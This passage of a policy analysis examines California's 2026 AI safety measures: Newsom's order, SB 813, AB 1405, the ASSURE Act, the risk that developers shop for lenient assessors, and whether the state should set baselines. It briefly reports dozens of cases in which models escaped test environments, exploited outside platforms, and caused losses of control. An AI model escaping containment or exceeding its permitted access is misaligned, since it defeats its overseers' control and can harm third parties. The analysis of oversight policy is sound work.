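- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover more losses of control.

On the second idea, the order would have let private verifiers decide which standards were adequate. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for every AI company. It also recommends compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and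 to cap recursive self-improvement.

The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

Newsom's office justified the recommendations by citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. So many cases are good evidence that developers' own containment was inadequate, but weaker evidence that a state standard would have prevented the escapes. This is because nobody has published a count of the tests that stayed contained, or compared the precautions in those tests with the precautions in the tests where models escaped.

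The incidents also expose a problem with the Carnegie argument. SB 53 was supposed to give the government evidence, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the law's reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose it, and a company that kept quiet might not have broken the law.

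Developers would keep some freedom under the state's plan. They would write their own protocols for containing and shutting down a model, subject to outside verification, and they could always exceed the baseline. How much freedom that is depends on how officials word the baseline. Here are two invented versions:

- "A developer must be able to stop every running copy of a model within ten minutes, and must demonstrate this to an assessor every three months."
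- "A developer must install the following switch in every data centre that runs its models."

The first is a performance-based rule that leaves the engineering to the developer, while the second gives the developer almost no choice. It isn't clear from the Governor's summary which kind California would write.

### SB 813 and AB 1405: the state approves the assessors

Nine days before his order, Newsom signed two laws that take an intermediate approach. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

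An earlier draft of SB 813 would have done more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the successive drafts, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyses the draft that legislators were considering in July 2026. The table compares three of the drafts.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the safety standard | What a developer would gain by passing |
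|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A private body designated by the Attorney General, within minimum requirements | A presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over injury or property damage |
| June 2026 | A seven-member state commission, with one minimum and one advanced standard | A finding that its system substantially exceeds the minimum |
| Signed in September 2026 | Each assessor proposes its own methods | An audit counts as relevant evidence in court, but isn't conclusive |

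Legislators removed the commission and its standards on 24 August, and the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed the removal in a letter the next day. Twelve weeks later, the Governor's agency recommended state standards again, and this time they would be compulsory.

The Government Operations Agency still has to decide who qualifies as an assessor. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires it to consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the firms under assessment. When setting its criteria, the agency must also "identify and consider" existing standards and best practices, including those of AI developers. SB 813 therefore has its own flexible compliance clause, under which the state, rather than developers, must consider the standards.

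Applicants tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they plan to use. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, help identify standards. The state decides who may assess a model but leaves the method largely to the assessor. The act doesn't set a level of risk at which a model should fail.

The legislature gave the agency until January 2028 to finish this work, and Newsom's order brought the date forward to May 2027. The registry was due by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom wants it ready by December 2027. He leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to hold the agency to both dates.

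### Shopping for a lenient assessor

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an assessor. A developer that does can compare assessors, then choose and pay one.

Under the law, an assessor's payment can't depend on the result, and the assessor must be free of the developer's control. The agency has to draw up procedures for suspending assessors that misrepresent their work or have a conflict of interest. According to a summary of AB 1405 published by CalMatters, an auditor also may not negotiate for a job with a client during an audit. A developer can still read about several assessors' methods and hire the one whose tests its model is most likely to pass.

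Even honest assessors make mistakes, and a developer could exploit this by hiring several and showing people only the best report. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish the others. Suppose there are four assessors, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A developer that hires all four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one clean report for such a model, compared with 20% if it hires only one. Real assessors would often miss the same things, which would lower the 59% figure.

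The Business Software Alliance complains instead that the law could push companies into audits they don't need. SB 813 gives weight in court to an audit done under an "identified" standard, but it has no clear process for identifying one. A cautious company might therefore buy an audit purely to defend itself against lawsuits. The alliance also objects that assessors don't have to show any minimum experience or independent validation of their methods.

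These worries could come true together, leaving California with weak assessors that carry a state designation, like New Zealand's private building certifiers, and companies that feel obliged to hire them.

Anthropic proposed a partial remedy in June 2026, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The government or a fund with several contributors could pay evaluators, so that none depends on a single developer. Evaluators would also publish their reviews and be free to criticise the developer, including how it treated them.

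### AB 1: the state picks the evaluator

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 as a revision of SB 53. Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer, instead of letting developers choose them. METR's team has a similar position at Anthropic today, but only because Anthropic invited it.

Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before releasing them or using them internally. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of such an incident would cover losses of control like those of summer 2026. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

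AB 1 would bring more developers under the law. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with over $500 million in revenue, while AB 1's would apply to those that spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. AB 1's duties would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, which SB 53's do not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill also lowers the threshold for a model to 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk.

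Bauer-Kahan's summary of the new duties covers assessment, oversight and emergencies, but doesn't mention a state-written limit on acceptable risk. If the final act has no such limit, a developer might still decide that a danger is tolerable even after an evaluator finds that the developer understated it. The state might be able to use its emergency powers to step in, but probably only once it could point to an incident.

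An on-site evaluator also has to be competent. US meat inspectors were in every plant but couldn't tell whether a safety plan was sound. Qualified people may be hard to find because dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

AB 1's backers include the Speaker of the Assembly, who is a co-author, and the state's Department of Justice, a co-sponsor that would help enforce it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. He also endorses SB 27, a much more aggressive bill from the same day. Whichever best practices a developer chose, SB 27 would limit the share of computing power it could use for AI research and development, and could eventually limit how fast its models improve.

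### Should the state set a baseline?

Opponents' best argument is that the state will choose badly. When SB 813 still included a standards commission, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough to judge tests and audits for every use of AI. Established standards bodies draw on thousands of experts over many years. The Business Software Alliance adds that official approval would favour particular methods before anyone knows which are best, and that California's rules might conflict with international standards.

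A bad baseline can be worse than none, because developers would spend money meeting it and the public would trust the result. If California had written Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability into law in January 2026, developers might still be running them and reporting compliance, even though the models had become too capable for the tests by the summer.

The best reply is that setting a baseline is much easier than finding the best method. A baseline only has to rule out plainly inadequate methods, as the ban on the basic practice did in the earlier menu example. Officials can require a developer to have someone check, before a hacking test, that the model can't reach other companies' systems, even if they don't know the ideal way to contain a model. A developer with a better idea could still add it.

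This reply works well for containment, shutdown and incident reporting, which outsiders can check. For tests of dangerous capabilities, which go out of date faster, the state could require an independent assessment and let the assessor choose the test. Someone other than the developer would need to pick the assessor.

Several developers no longer make the opponents' argument. Anthropic made it against SB 1047 in 2024, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for "more serious and binding regulation", according to the Assembly committee. He wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

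OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405 and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, Xinhua reported. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The company wants governments to set standards that build on industry practice while "retaining authority over requirements". Both companies belong to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed SB 813 partly because it considered outside audits premature.

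Large companies can have selfish reasons to welcome regulation, since they can afford tests that smaller rivals can't and a national law might spare them from stricter state laws. Their support makes it harder to argue that no developer could accept a baseline, but it doesn't show that any particular baseline would work.

The Chamber of Commerce asked whether the commission's standards would go through California's ordinary rulemaking procedure, with public comment, evidence and review by the courts. Those safeguards would help officials avoid mistakes but make mistakes slower to correct. For example, the public gets at least 45 days to comment on a proposed rule, and a separate state office then reviews it. A rule that every model must have a working off switch could still be useful years after that process, but a list of approved tests for biological weapons risk might be out of date before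 it took effect.
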